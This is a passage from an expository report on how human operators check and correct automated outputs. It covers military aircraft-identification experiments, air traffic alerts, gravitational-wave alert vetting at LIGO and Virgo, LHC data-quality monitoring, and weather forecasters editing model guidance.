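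Trust predicted reliance and joint accuracy only modestly (correlations of 0.31 and 0.32), and these correlations may be weak evidence about individual differences. They appear to pool all 80 students, and students with the better aid both trusted it more and did better with it, so the quality of the aid alone could produce much of the correlation.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students treated the aid as a teammate, feeling that they should make some use of its help but also contribute something themselves. In an older experiment by Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer on advice between people, experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, and even novices accepted no more than about 40% of the advice they got. If people give any adviser a moderate weight, they will underuse a good machine and overuse a poor one without being biased for or against machines. This explains the quality-control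 results better than overconfidence does, although the experiment did not test it directly.

### Cadets and aircraft

Few experiments test the same people for both errors, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did so in *What is Human in Judgment?* because armed forces are adopting software that recommends targets. They cite the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example of people rejecting right advice. They say that the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

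The participants were 236 cadets from the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right about half the time, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

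In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. The two groups reportedly rejected right advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from accepting wrong advice does not keep them from rejecting right advice.

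The 44% in the second pair of figures seems to include people who kept a right answer that the AI had just confirmed. The AI was right in about half of the trials. Someone who guessed at random would already have had the right answer in half of those, so right advice would have contradicted them in only a quarter of all trials. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and at that accuracy right advice would have contradicted them in only about 12% of trials. If so, the study doesn't show that aversion is the more common error, or that cadets and the public are equally prone to it.

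The difference between cadets and the public in accepting wrong advice is better supported. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice accuracy, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. But cadets also changed their answers less often overall, which would itself reduce how often they followed wrong advice. Better evidence of good judgement is that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public switched about equally often under both descriptions (11.7% against 11.4%).

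Training may explain this, but the study cannot establish that because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became far more familiar in between. Neither group showed a measurable preference for human advice over the AI's, so people who kept their own answers probably did so more from self-confidence than from aversion to algorithms.

### When ignoring alarms is right

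An operator who ignores most alarms may have judged them correctly. In the earlier example with one fault in 200 periods, only 9% of alarms were true. If responding means stopping the beam and losing an hour of a visiting team's three days, a crew could reasonably ignore many of them.

In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of the alerts air traffic controllers received about possible conflicts between aircraft en route were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. These estimates are based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they are not independent proof that the controllers were right to ignore the alerts.

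Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, avoided this problem by examining radar tracks. For each of 497 conflict alerts, they determined whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and whether the two aircraft came too close. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they had already seen the conflict.

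The controllers had a good view of the situation, which they were already watching as part of their main job. Participants in many alarm experiments lack such a view. The alert was a second opinion, so losing some faith in it did the controllers little harm. Whether an instrument crew is in the same position depends on the instrument. An operator who has been watching the beam all shift can doubt a beam alarm with little risk. But a crew that looks at a particular vacuum pump only when its alarm sounds has no other evidence, so a cry-wolf effect there could be harmful.

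Response rates alone are not enough to distinguish sound judgement from bias. That also requires knowing how many of the ignored alarms were true, what other evidence the operator had and how serious each mistake would have been.

### What predicts which error occurs

Operators' stated trust in a machine is a weak predictor of whether they will use it. Drnec and colleagues describe experiments in which people reported high trust in a machine but chose to work by hand, and others in which people under heavy workload relied on a poor machine they said they distrusted.

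The effort needed to form an independent opinion seems to be a better predictor of whether people reject advice. In the experiments with dots, faces and quality control, people could see the evidence and relied too much on their own reading of it when the aid was good. Participants in the flight and capsule simulations had other tasks and had to look for the evidence, and many accepted wrong advice or missed faults. The radiologists who followed wrong AI suggestions are an exception, because they had the mammograms in front of them. An authoritative suggestion about an ambiguous image can evidently outweigh a person's own reading.

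False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so a crew could doubt the software's alarms too much and still trust it too much when it raises none. No one appears to have tested this prediction in an instrument control room.

The quality-control experiment suggests that whether operators tend to reject good advice or accept bad advice also depends on how the machine compares with them, because people adjust to the difference but not far enough. A crew is likely to keep rejecting good advice for a while after an update greatly improves the facility's software. It is also likely to keep accepting bad advice when the beam drifts into conditions the software was not built for, until someone notices the mistakes.

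## How well do people check automated flags at gravitational-wave and particle detectors?

Gravitational-wave observatories have produced one of the few detailed field records of people checking a machine's output. Software flags possible signals, a team decides within minutes or hours whether each one is believable, and a slower analysis later re-examines the same data. Particle-detector collaborations employ many more people to check data but have published much less about how often those people are right.

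### From search software to public alert

A passing gravitational wave stretches space slightly in one direction and squeezes it in another. The two LIGO detectors, at Hanford in Washington and Livingston in Louisiana, and the Virgo detector near Pisa use lasers to compare the lengths of two perpendicular arms. Most of the search programs described in *Low-Latency Gravitational Wave Alerts for Multi-Messenger Astronomy* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2019) compare incoming data with a bank of predicted waveforms, record each good match as a *trigger*, and look for triggers that occur in different detectors at nearly the same time. To find out how often noise alone would produce such a coincidence, some programs shift one detector's triggers in time relative to the other's. Any coincidences found after the shift must be accidental, and their frequency gives the candidate's *false-alarm rate*.

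A candidate's estimated false-alarm rate is sound only if the noise at the time of the candidate resembles the noise used for comparison, which for one program was about five hours of data. The detectors also produce *glitches*, short bursts of noise that can imitate a signal. Álvarez-López, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *GSpyNetTree-O4* that the LIGO detectors had about one glitch a minute during the first part of the fourth observing run. People therefore check promising candidates for problems that the false-alarm rate does not account for.

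### Approving alerts, then retracting them

In the second observing run, from November 2016 to August 2017, people had to approve every alert before it went out to astronomers. Operators on site had one minute to check for anything unusual, such as a thunderstorm or a truck near the building. Experts on the detectors and the software then held a call to review the data and readings from the surrounding sensors and decide whether to release the candidate. They rejected about half of the candidates because of glitches.

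They released 14 alerts, and later analysis confirmed six as real events. If none of the rejected triggers was real, vetting raised the share of real events from about a fifth of the triggers to 43% of the alerts. Vetting also took time. According to the times listed by Abbott and colleagues, half of the alerts went out within about 40 minutes of the event. The fastest took 22 minutes and the slowest took 16 hours, though technical problems contributed to the longest delays.

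The third run, from April 2019 to March 2020, reversed the order: software sent the alerts automatically, and a rapid response team then confirmed or retracted them. *GWTC-3* (2021), a catalogue of detections, reports that the median time to send an alert the team did not later retract was 7.3 minutes in the first half of the run and 5.8 minutes in the second. It also reports that the team took a median of about 30 minutes to vet a candidate and send its own notice. Human vetting was not much faster than before, but telescopes could start observing without waiting for it. On the automation scale described earlier, the second run operated at level 5, where the machine acts if a person approves, and the third at level 7, where it acts and then informs people.

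Sending alerts before people approve them makes sense because astronomers can stop observing if an alert is retracted, but they can't recover half an hour spent waiting for approval. It also means they more often start observing candidates that are later retracted. *Rapid data quality investigations of gravitational-wave events with the Data Quality Report* (Davis, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 candidates from the third observing run, of which 23 were retracted.

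Most of the alerts retracted in the second half of the run had a clear signal in only one detector, according to *GWTC-3*. Noise in a second detector is largely independent, so comparing the two is the software's best protection against glitches. When the second detector is offline or records no signal, people have to catch the glitches the software misses.

### The signal under the noise burst

People also recovered real signals that the automatic procedures had rejected or passed over. At 12:41 UTC on 17 August 2017, the software found a signal at Hanford alone. Livingston had recorded it too, but the software had rejected that detector's trigger because of a loud glitch, and the signal in Virgo was too weak to detect. Under the rules of the second run, a trigger from a single detector did not normally qualify for an alert.

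Two facts made this signal hard to dismiss. From the Hanford data alone, the software estimated that noise would produce such a strong match only about once in 9,000 years. NASA's Fermi satellite had also detected a burst of gamma rays less than two seconds after the signal. A satellite and a ground detector share no noise, so their errors are close to independent, which is the ideal case in signal detection theory for combining two sources. The team sent its first notice 27 minutes after the event. The map in the notice covered the entire sky because a single detector gives very little information about direction.

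Analysts then returned to the Livingston data. A plot of frequency against time showed the signal as a long rising track, with the glitch cutting across it about a second before the end. The signal had lasted more than a minute and the glitch only a small fraction of a second, so they could multiply the data by a window function that falls to zero around the glitch and equals one elsewhere, and lose very little of the signal. About five hours after the event, they sent out a map based on all three detectors, which narrowed the source's location to a few tens of square degrees. Telescopes then found the light from two merged neutron stars in the galaxy NGC 4993. The event is now known as GW170817.

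Two of the other five confirmed alerts also depended on people. Hanford was undergoing regular maintenance during one event, and the calibration was not in its normal state during the other. Abbott and colleagues credit "expert vigilance rather than automated procedures" for recovering both, although the alerts went out almost 14 hours and more than six and a half hours after the events.

In all three cases, the software had applied a sensible rule for excluding bad data, and people could see that the reason for the rule applied to little or none of the data. This is good evidence that experts can find signals the software misses, but it comes only from cases that ended well, because a signal that both overlooked would not appear in the record. The software was also improving quickly, and the number of triggers that the team had to reject fell by 80% from the first half of the run to the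 second.

### A second look at the third run

Most of the team's time goes on finding out whether noise could have caused or distorted a candidate. The chance of a glitch nearby is high. If glitches arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the probability of at least one in a period of length $T$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

Davis, Yarbrough and colleagues assume that each detector has one glitch a minute and that analysts might use eight seconds of data for a typical black-hole merger. They calculate about a 12% chance of a glitch during those eight seconds in one detector, and about a one-in-three chance of a glitch in at least one of three detectors.

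The Data Quality Report automates much of this search. It runs a set of tests on the data around each candidate. Some check the main data for excess power, and others check thousands of auxiliary sensors for matching disturbances. To see how well the tests would have done in the third run, Davis and colleagues ran an updated version on the 79 candidates. They counted a test as raising a flag when its $p$-value was below 0.05, which means roughly that clean data would produce such an extreme result less than 5% of the time.

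For their main result, Davis and colleagues vetted every candidate again by hand, to one standard and separately for each detector. They did this rather than treat the response team's original verdicts as correct because earlier work had found that experts differed significantly in what they counted as a problem. They found problems in 52 of 204 cases. The software flagged 50 of these (96%) and 37 of the 152 clean cases (24%).

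The second vetting is also a rare measurement of how well people agree with each other. The counts below come from the paper's candidate lists, and a candidate counts as having a problem if at least one detector had one.

| Original verdict | Second look found a problem | Second look found none |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted, or kept with a warning | 33 | 0 |
| Passed | 8 | 38 |

The two verdicts agree on 71 of the 79 candidates, or 90%. If the eight disagreements were random slips, about half should have gone the other way, so the second look probably applied a stricter standard or benefited from more time. In three of the eight, the only problem was in Virgo, the least sensitive of the three detectors, and the original team may have considered it harmless. The agreement on the 33 candidates with problems is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper doesn't describe the second look as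 blind to the original verdicts.

The software disagreed with people much more often. Davis and colleagues attribute this partly to tests that react to real irregularities which people don't regard as problems, and partly to tuning on other data. Having many tests and detectors increases the disagreement, because a single flag from any of them marks a candidate. If each of three detectors has a 24% chance of a false flag, a clean candidate has a $1 - 0.76^3 = 56\%$ chance of getting at least one.

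Davis and colleagues considered how the third run would have gone if it had been partly automated, with people seeing only the candidates that the software flagged. The software would have flagged every candidate with a known problem, but also 59% of those without one. People would have overridden it on 45% of the flagged candidates, and only 24% of all candidates would have needed no human attention.

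Those percentages correspond to 60 flagged candidates and 27 overrides, and they are consistent only if the original verdicts are treated as correct. But the second look found problems in eight of the candidates that the original team had passed. The software probably flagged most of these, since it caught nearly all problems in the main test. So in up to eight of the 27 overrides, people would have overruled a flag that other experts considered correct.

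A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags, but at a false-alarm rate of 10% the software would miss more than a quarter of the problems. One test, a neural network called GSpyNetTree that recognises the shapes of common glitches, raised no false alarms but found only 37% of the problems. Álvarez-López and colleagues report that the version used in the fourth run identified between 95.4% and 97.9% of glitches in their own test data. The two results are compatible because that test data contained the kinds of glitch the network had learned to recognise, while the third-run candidates also had other problems, some of them in Virgo, which the network was not mainly designed for. A facility that knew only the higher figures would expect far too much from the network.

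Automation helps most when there are too many sensors for anyone to search quickly for the evidence. Before retracting the candidate S191110af, the original team took several days to link it to excess noise from a controller at Hanford. The updated software found the link within five minutes of getting the data it needed.

### Which candidates people see in the fourth run

In the fourth run, from May 2023 to November 2025, the report also affected which candidates people examined immediately. According to *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts of the Fourth Observing Run* (2026), if any test flags a problem or fails to run, the response team on shift examines the candidate within minutes. A candidate with no flags needs no further human review at that stage. Volunteers on one-week shifts later re-examine every candidate, with the results of slower tests. After the first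 part of the run, the developers gave each test its own threshold, based on its record of true and false alarms, which reduced spurious flags.

Software also filters candidates before people vet them. *GWTC-5.0* (2026) counts 1,820 candidates that the search programs announced in the second part of the run. People vetted only the 114 most significant. Nine of those 114 were retracted, three because of triggers from early-warning searches, which look for a signal before the two objects have merged. The 2026 LIGO paper attributes most of the nine retractions to concerns about the search programs, while scattered light contributed to three and environmental noise to one.

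| Observing run | When people checked | Candidates in the count | Retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | After the alert | 79 | 23 (29%) |
| Fourth, first part | After the alert | 93 | 11 (12%) |
| Fourth, second part | After the alert | 114 | 9 (8%) |

The figures for the first part of the fourth run come from *GWTC-4.0* (2025). The share of retractions could have fallen because better search software or a stricter alert threshold left people fewer false candidates to retract, or because people overlooked more false candidates. The fall therefore does not show that people became better at checking.

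Later analyses have not identified any mistakes among 19 retractions. *GWTC-2* (2020) reports that none of the eight retracted candidates from the first half of the third run remained significant after follow-up. None of the 11 from the first part of the fourth run reappeared in later searches, even at a lenient threshold of two false alarms a day. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 15%. The later searches also use the same detectors and exclude some of the same noisy data, so both the original check and the later search could miss a signal buried in a glitch.

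The team sometimes keeps a false candidate. *GWSkyNet-Multi II* (2025) mentions S240422ed, which was never retracted but has since been reclassified as a glitch. In the first part of the fourth run, five candidates the team had kept did not reappear in the later searches at a threshold of one false alarm a year. At least three of the five still had an even or better chance of being real, so they can't all be counted as mistakes.

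The collaboration deliberately keeps doubtful candidates and retracts only clear failures. Davis and colleagues explain that it demands strong evidence before declaring a candidate to be noise, because it does not want to discard a real signal. In signal detection terms, it has set its criterion to favour false alarms over misses, which is reasonable if losing a neutron-star merger is worse than wasting a night at a telescope.

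People are still needed to check candidates alongside the automated report, and they do not always decide quickly. The report's developers aim for results within five minutes, so that a team can confirm or retract a candidate within ten. In one case from the fourth observing run, a GSpyNetTree flag contributed to a retraction about 40 minutes after the software had found the candidate.

### The secret signal of 2010

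Before the first detection in 2015, LIGO and Virgo had no real signals on which to test their procedures, so they used false ones. A small group was allowed to secretly add a false signal by moving the detectors' mirrors, and everyone else knew only that this might happen. Davis and colleagues trace the formal vetting of candidates back to these *blind injections*.

On 16 September 2010, the search software reported a strong candidate within minutes. The team sent its approximate position to telescopes, which observed that part of the sky. Researchers then spent months checking the instruments, calculating the false-alarm rate and drafting a paper. Abadie and colleagues (2012) estimated that noise would produce such a candidate less than once in 7,000 years. The signal was nicknamed the "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. In March 2011,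 when the paper was ready, the group revealed that it had planted the signal.

The exercise tested the software, the alerts, the vetting and the statistics together, and unlike the later records it had a known right answer. It showed that the procedures would not dismiss a strong signal, but not how often they would miss a weak one. Because it used a planted signal, it also could not measure how often people accept a glitch. The researchers knew that any candidate might be a test, which may have made them more careful than usual.

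### Histograms and their references

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that collides protons, operators on shift routinely check data by eye. The monitoring software of a detector such as CMS or LHCb turns fresh data into histograms, which show, for example, how many particles hit each part of the detector. The operator compares each histogram with a reference histogram, displayed beside or behind it, from an earlier period that experts judged to be good. A dead component appears as a gap, a noisy one as a spike, and a calibration error often as a shift of the whole distribution. The operator marks the data as good or bad, or calls an expert.

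Some differences from the reference are due to chance. A bin with $n$ entries varies randomly by about $\sqrt{n}$, so in a healthy histogram with 100 bins, about five will lie more than two standard deviations from their expected values. A shifter who rejects a histogram when any bin is three standard deviations out would reject 24% of healthy histograms, while one who uses a threshold of four would reject 0.6%. Shifters judge by eye and don't calculate standard deviations, but two careful people with different ideas of what looks odd can differ just as much in how many histograms they reject.

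Plots can be hard to judge even with more data. With 10,000 entries in a bin, random variation is only 1%, so a harmless 4% change in beam conditions stands out as clearly as a fault would. The shifter then has to work out whether the detector has changed or the reference is out of date, and may not be able to tell from the histogram alone. Most shifters are not experts, so here too they can reach different verdicts from the same plots.

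### Sending only the doubtful data to people

If shifters agree about the obvious cases, software could handle those and leave the rest to people. Borisyak, Ratnikov and colleagues (2017) proposed this for CMS in *Towards automation of data quality system for CERN CMS experiment*. They trained a classifier on data from 2010 that experts had already labelled. The classifier gives each block of data a score. The software accepts blocks that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

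Two error rates determine the thresholds. The *loss rate* is the share of good data that the system throws away, and the *pollution rate* is the share of bad data among what it keeps. Physicists set a limit on each, and the software automates as much as those limits allow. Tighter limits push the thresholds apart and send more data to people. On the 2010 data, the proposed system could process at least 20% of the samples automatically without noticeably worse results.

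That leaves people with up to 80% of the work, including all of the hard cases. In an invented example, the software handles 2,000 of 10,000 blocks of data and gets three wrong. If shifters misjudge 2% of the other 8,000, they add 160 errors. The whole system's loss and pollution would then depend almost entirely on the shifters' errors, which the test doesn't measure because it treats the experts' labels as correct.

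Jullian Parra and colleagues, whose prototype is aimed at monitoring of the kind done at LHCb, use two programs. A *predictor* labels each histogram as good or bad, and a *checker* decides whether to accept that label or call the shifter. Both learn by trial and error from rewards, so nobody has to set fixed thresholds in advance. The checker has to learn a trade-off. Let $p_m$ and $p_s$ be the probabilities that the predictor and the shifter are wrong about this histogram, $C_E$ the cost of a wrong label and $C_S$ the cost of calling the shifter. Calling is worthwhile when

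$$p_m - p_s > \frac{C_S}{C_E}$$

If a wrong label is as bad as 20 calls to the shifter, and the shifter is wrong 10% of the time, the checker should call whenever the predictor's chance of error exceeds 15%. The checker should call a less accurate shifter less often. Both error probabilities have to be for the histogram in question, because a shifter who is right 95% of the time on average may do little better than chance on ambiguous histograms.

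When the simulated shifters made random, unbiased mistakes, the prototype was more accurate than the labels it learned from. This is possible because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If five shifters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Shared mistakes don't cancel out, so if every shifter overlooks the same slow drift, the software learns to overlook it too.

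Selective calling has another weakness, which is that when the software is confident and wrong, it doesn't call anyone, so no one corrects it and it doesn't learn from the mistake. Jullian Parra and colleagues therefore discuss periodic checks of the software's output. Without them, a change in the detector could make the software wrong about the cases that people no longer see. So far they have tested the idea only on simplified synthetic data, with simulated shifters who do not get tired or defer to the software.

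### Eighteen per cent per window

False alarms are the main obstacle for *MEDIC*, the neural network for data monitoring. Its developers simulated a particle detector, switched off large regions of it to imitate faults, and trained the network to detect and locate them. The network judges one window of data at a time and wrongly reports a fault in 18% of healthy windows. If a new window arrived every minute, an eight-hour shift would produce about 86 false reports.

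The developers' solution is to raise an alarm only after several windows in a row look faulty, which they expect to reduce the false-alarm rate exponentially. If the windows were independent, the chance of $k$ false reports in a row would be $0.18^k$, or 3.2% for two windows and 0.02% for five. But the windows overlap, so an odd fluctuation in one is usually still present in the next.

In a simple model, the network's score behaves like an average over the data in the window, with random noise that follows a bell curve. The correlation between the scores of two windows then equals the fraction of data they share.

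| False reports in a row | No overlap | Half of each window shared with the next | 90% shared with the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Two | 3.2% | 7.5% | 13% |
| Five | 0.02% | – | 3–9% |

With 90% overlap, five consecutive windows cover only 1.4 times as much data as one window. They contain little more evidence than a single window, so the false-alarm rate remains more than a hundred times higher than it would be if the windows were independent. The rate would eventually fall exponentially as the required number of consecutive windows, $k$, increased, but much more slowly than $0.18^k$.

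Waiting for windows that share no data would solve this part of the problem but delay the alarm. It would not help with false reports that have a lasting cause. If a change in the beam makes healthy data look faulty, the network will wrongly flag one window after another until someone retrains it. The developers would need to measure how long false reports last on real data before they could promise shifters a particular alarm rate.

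Requiring a fault to show up in several windows in a row also makes the network miss more faults. If it detected a subtle fault in 90% of windows and its misses were independent, it would detect the fault in five consecutive windows only 59% of the time. The detection rate for a completely dead region would fall much less, because the region would look faulty in nearly every window.

### When the shifter's verdict is the truth

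None of these studies measured the accuracy of shifters or response teams both with and without an aid. Davis and colleagues compared software with people, Borisyak and colleagues measured how much work software could take over, and Jullian Parra and colleagues simulated the people. It is therefore unknown whether shifters catch more faults when they see a software verdict than when they work alone, or whether they start to accept the software's mistakes, as the radiologists and pathologists did.

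Treating human labels as the truth also distorts the comparison between people and software. Suppose shifters label 90% of histograms correctly and the software 95%, with independent errors. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 86\%$ of cases. A test against the shifters' labels would therefore put the software's accuracy at 86%, below the shifters' actual 90%. Perfect software would score 90%, and software that copied every human mistake would score 100%.

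Errors in shifters' labels distort the software's measured accuracy much more when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 histograms are faulty, and shifters catch eight of them but also reject 2% of the healthy ones. They then label about 28 histograms as bad, only eight of which are faulty. Judged against those labels, software that found all ten faults and raised no false alarms would appear to miss 20 of the 28 bad histograms and raise two false alarms. Adjusting the software to match the labels would make it less accurate.

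Davis and colleagues vetted the candidates again to a single standard, which removes some of the inconsistency between experts. The simulated faults used for *MEDIC* avoid this problem altogether, because its developers know exactly which regions they switched off. But shifters are least likely to disagree about faults like a large dead region, so the simulation provides certain labels mainly for the easy cases. The slow drifts and slightly odd histograms that divide shifters still have no reliable labels.

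## What happens when forecasters and seismic analysts correct machine output?

Weather forecasters and seismic analysts usually start with a forecast or a list of events produced by software, which they keep, change or discard. If both versions are stored, researchers can compare the accuracy of the edited version with that of the original. Weather forecasts can be checked against independent measurements, such as rain gauge readings. For a small earthquake under the ocean, the best record available is often the analysts' own bulletin, much as the response team's verdicts were the best record for gravitational-wave candidates.

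### Taking over a storm from the software

Forecasters worked with prototype warning software for three weeks each spring from 2014 to 2017 at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Oklahoma, run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). They handled live storms and archived ones replayed as if live. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) reports that 30 forecasters took part over the four years, three of them returning participants.

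From 2015, the forecasters could use ProbSevere, a program that combines radar, satellite and weather-model data. About every two minutes, it outlines each storm on a map and estimates the probability of severe weather. A forecaster could ignore it and draw everything by hand, use its output but redraw the outline, leave the outline to the program but change other details, or let it issue the whole forecast.

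In 2015 forecasters made about 60% of their forecasts entirely by hand. In 2016 they let the software control the outline in more than 80%. The guidance had changed little, and Karstens and colleagues attribute the shift to the editing tools. Early in the 2016 tests, some forecasters adjusted an automatic outline and issued the forecast without realising that the software had not saved their change. Some of the outlines that forecasters appeared to accept may therefore have been ones they had tried to correct. A facility that counts how often its operators accept advice could overestimate acceptance for the same reason.

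Forecasters also accepted some parts of the software's output more often than others. When they used some automation, they replaced the software's outline 10–20% of the time and its estimate of the storm's speed or direction 40–50% of the time. They replaced its prediction of how the probability would change, and the accompanying text, more than 80% of the time. They kept the software's starting probability in about 5% of cases in 2016 and about 30% in 2017, after the developers replaced a default straight-line decline with a machine-learned prediction.

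Forecasters rejected the 2015 tornado guidance almost completely. It flagged so many areas of rotating wind that they deleted its output and started again, and they asked to keep drawing tornado threats by hand. The software also lost track of storms that merged or split. Forecasters then took full control of those storms, which removed the error but meant they had to keep updating the outlines themselves. In 2016 the developers let them transfer their edits to the new outline instead. This worked well when there were few storms, but some events broke the tracking so often that repairing it became a separate task.

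### Less drawing, more supervising

Forecasters had asked for automation because manual work became difficult as the number of storms grew. *Findings from the 2014 Hazardous Weather Testbed Probabilistic Hazard Information Experiment* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2014) reports that the six forecasters in the first year found the workload manageable up to about four or five hazards at once.

*Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis* (James, Ling and colleagues, 2020) studied the nine forecasters who took part in 2016. Their workload averaged 46.6 on a questionnaire scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 19. The automated guidance helped forecasters follow more threats, but it was also among the main contributors to their workload.

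Forecasters took about 163 seconds to update a severe thunderstorm forecast with automated guidance and 302 seconds to update a tornado forecast without it. Automation can't account for all of the difference. Tornado threats cover a smaller area and require more care, so those forecasts would probably have taken longer with any software.

### Did the edits improve the warnings?

The 2014 tests included a controlled comparison on only two hailstorms. *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* reports that probabilistic forecasts made with the new tools were more skilful than conventional warnings. The comparison tested a new kind of forecast and did not isolate the value of correcting machine output.

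Working with the archived storms of 2017, forecasters issued 2,428 forecasts for 186 storms that the software had outlined. Researchers then removed the forecasters' changes to the outline and motion and scored both versions against reports of severe weather. With the changes, about 75% of the forecast areas contained a report at the time it occurred, compared with 70% without them. Both versions covered about 60% of the reports. The software's version did slightly better 20 to 30 minutes ahead, and the forecasters' version did better further ahead.

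These differences are small, but the comparison doesn't measure what may be the forecasters' largest contribution, which is choosing which storms to warn about and for how long. The "automation only" version kept those choices. In a three-month sample from 2015, fewer than 1% of the storm outlines ProbSevere produced belonged to a storm with a report of severe weather, so choosing the right storms matters far more than moving an outline by a few kilometres.

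The researchers also scored the probabilities against ProbSevere's own later estimates rather than the observed weather. Forecasters typically changed the predicted probability by only about three percentage points, and both the original and adjusted probabilities came close to the later estimates. The scores therefore show that the forecasters and the software agreed, but not which was right about the storm.

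In 2016, forecasters had to choose a probability threshold, and the warning covered only the area above it. This seems to have made warnings worse. In an example from Karstens and colleagues (2018), the forecast probability rises above 80% only between 25 and 50 minutes ahead, so an 80% threshold produces a small warning area that is some distance from the storm and takes effect long after the forecaster issues the warning. The forecasters may have judged the storm well, but the software turned their judgement into a warning they would not have drawn. In 2017, the developers removed the choice and made the warning cover the whole forecast area.

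### Rain, temperature and a rising baseline

The longest record of human edits comes from routine forecasts. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, compared forecasts from a US national centre with the computer models that its forecasters used. For rain they mostly used the *threat score*:

$$\text{threat score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

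The score leaves out correct forecasts of no heavy rain because heavy rain, like an instrument fault, is so rare that plain accuracy would be misleading.

Over two decades, the forecasters' next-day scores for at least an inch of rain in 24 hours were 20–40% higher than those of the two main American models and 5–15% higher than those of the more accurate European model. The forecasters clearly improved on single models, although timing gave them some help. Their forecast came out three to seven hours after the model runs it was compared with, so they could look at newer observations.

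The human forecasters had no such advantage over another of the centre's automatic products, which was statistically as good in 2012 and ready about an hour earlier. It used an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from different models or slightly different starting conditions. The product combined several models, corrected their typical errors and added local detail.

| Baseline | How the human forecast compared |
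|---|---|
| American models, an inch of rain, next day | 20–40% better |
| European model, an inch of rain, next day | 5–15% better |
| Corrected multi-model ensemble, an inch of rain, next day | No significant difference in 2012 |
| Statistically corrected American model, maximum temperature | 4–5% better |
| Corrected European ensemble, maximum temperature, 5–7 days ahead | Significantly worse in 2012 |

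A forecaster's measured advantage therefore depends on which machine forecast the evaluator uses for comparison. Evaluators would recommend keeping people in charge of every forecast if they used only the first two rows, and leaving temperatures at that range to the software if they used only the last.

Some of the human advantage over the raw models came from work that simple arithmetic can do. If a model usually runs two degrees too warm in a valley, an experienced forecaster subtracts two degrees. The centre's software does this by keeping a running average of past errors:

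$$B_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,B_{\text{past}} + w\,B_{\text{current}}$$

Here $B_{\text{current}}$ is the latest error, $B_{\text{past}}$ is the average so far, and $w$ is the 2% weight given to the latest error. The software subtracts $B_{\text{new}}$ from the next forecast.

The small weight keeps one strange day from distorting the correction, but it also makes the software slow to adapt. Suppose a model with no previous bias suddenly starts running four degrees too warm, and the software updates its average once a day. After 34 days, the software will have removed only half of the bias, because $0.98^{34}$ is about one half. A forecaster who notices the problem in the first week can make a better correction. Once the average has caught up, a forecaster who still subtracts four degrees will correct the same error twice.

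Averaging several models supplies another part of what a good forecaster used to add. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright describe a simple consensus that averages statistically corrected forecasts from two or more models. It had already done particularly well against human forecasters in contests in the 1990s. Averaging helps because the models' errors are partly independent and so partly cancel, as with the two observers discussed earlier.

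### Large edits and small ones

Forecasters might still improve on the software on unusual days, when it has few similar cases to learn from. Novak and colleagues tested this with temperature forecasts for four to seven days ahead. Forecasters' small changes to the statistically corrected American model reduced its error by about 5%, while their rare changes of 8°F (4.4°C) or more reduced it by about 15%.

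This is good evidence that forecasters can recognise some large errors. The large changes helped on average, but many must have overshot or gone the wrong way. If every change of at least 8°F had gone the right way without overshooting, the average error would have fallen by at least 8°F, which would be only a 15% improvement if the model's errors averaged more than 50°F. A better baseline was also available, and this result doesn't show whether the same forecasters would have improved the corrected European ensemble by overruling it on the same days.

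The rain record only partly supports the idea that people improve most on machine forecasts in extreme events. In predicting three inches of rain in a day, forecasters did much better than some of the single models one day ahead, but again no better than the corrected ensemble. Three days ahead, they had no significant advantage over any of the competitive models.

Novak and colleagues sensibly conclude that forecasters should start from the most skilful guidance and change it only when they are highly confident. Forecasters also need quick feedback on how their forecasts compare with that guidance. Telling them that they beat a weak model will encourage them to keep making edits that worsen a strong model's forecasts.

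### Hurricanes and machine-learned forecasts

Machine-learned weather models have raised the baseline again. The US National Hurricane Center first used them in real-time operations in 2025. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared that season's official forecasts with those of the models available to forecasters before each deadline.

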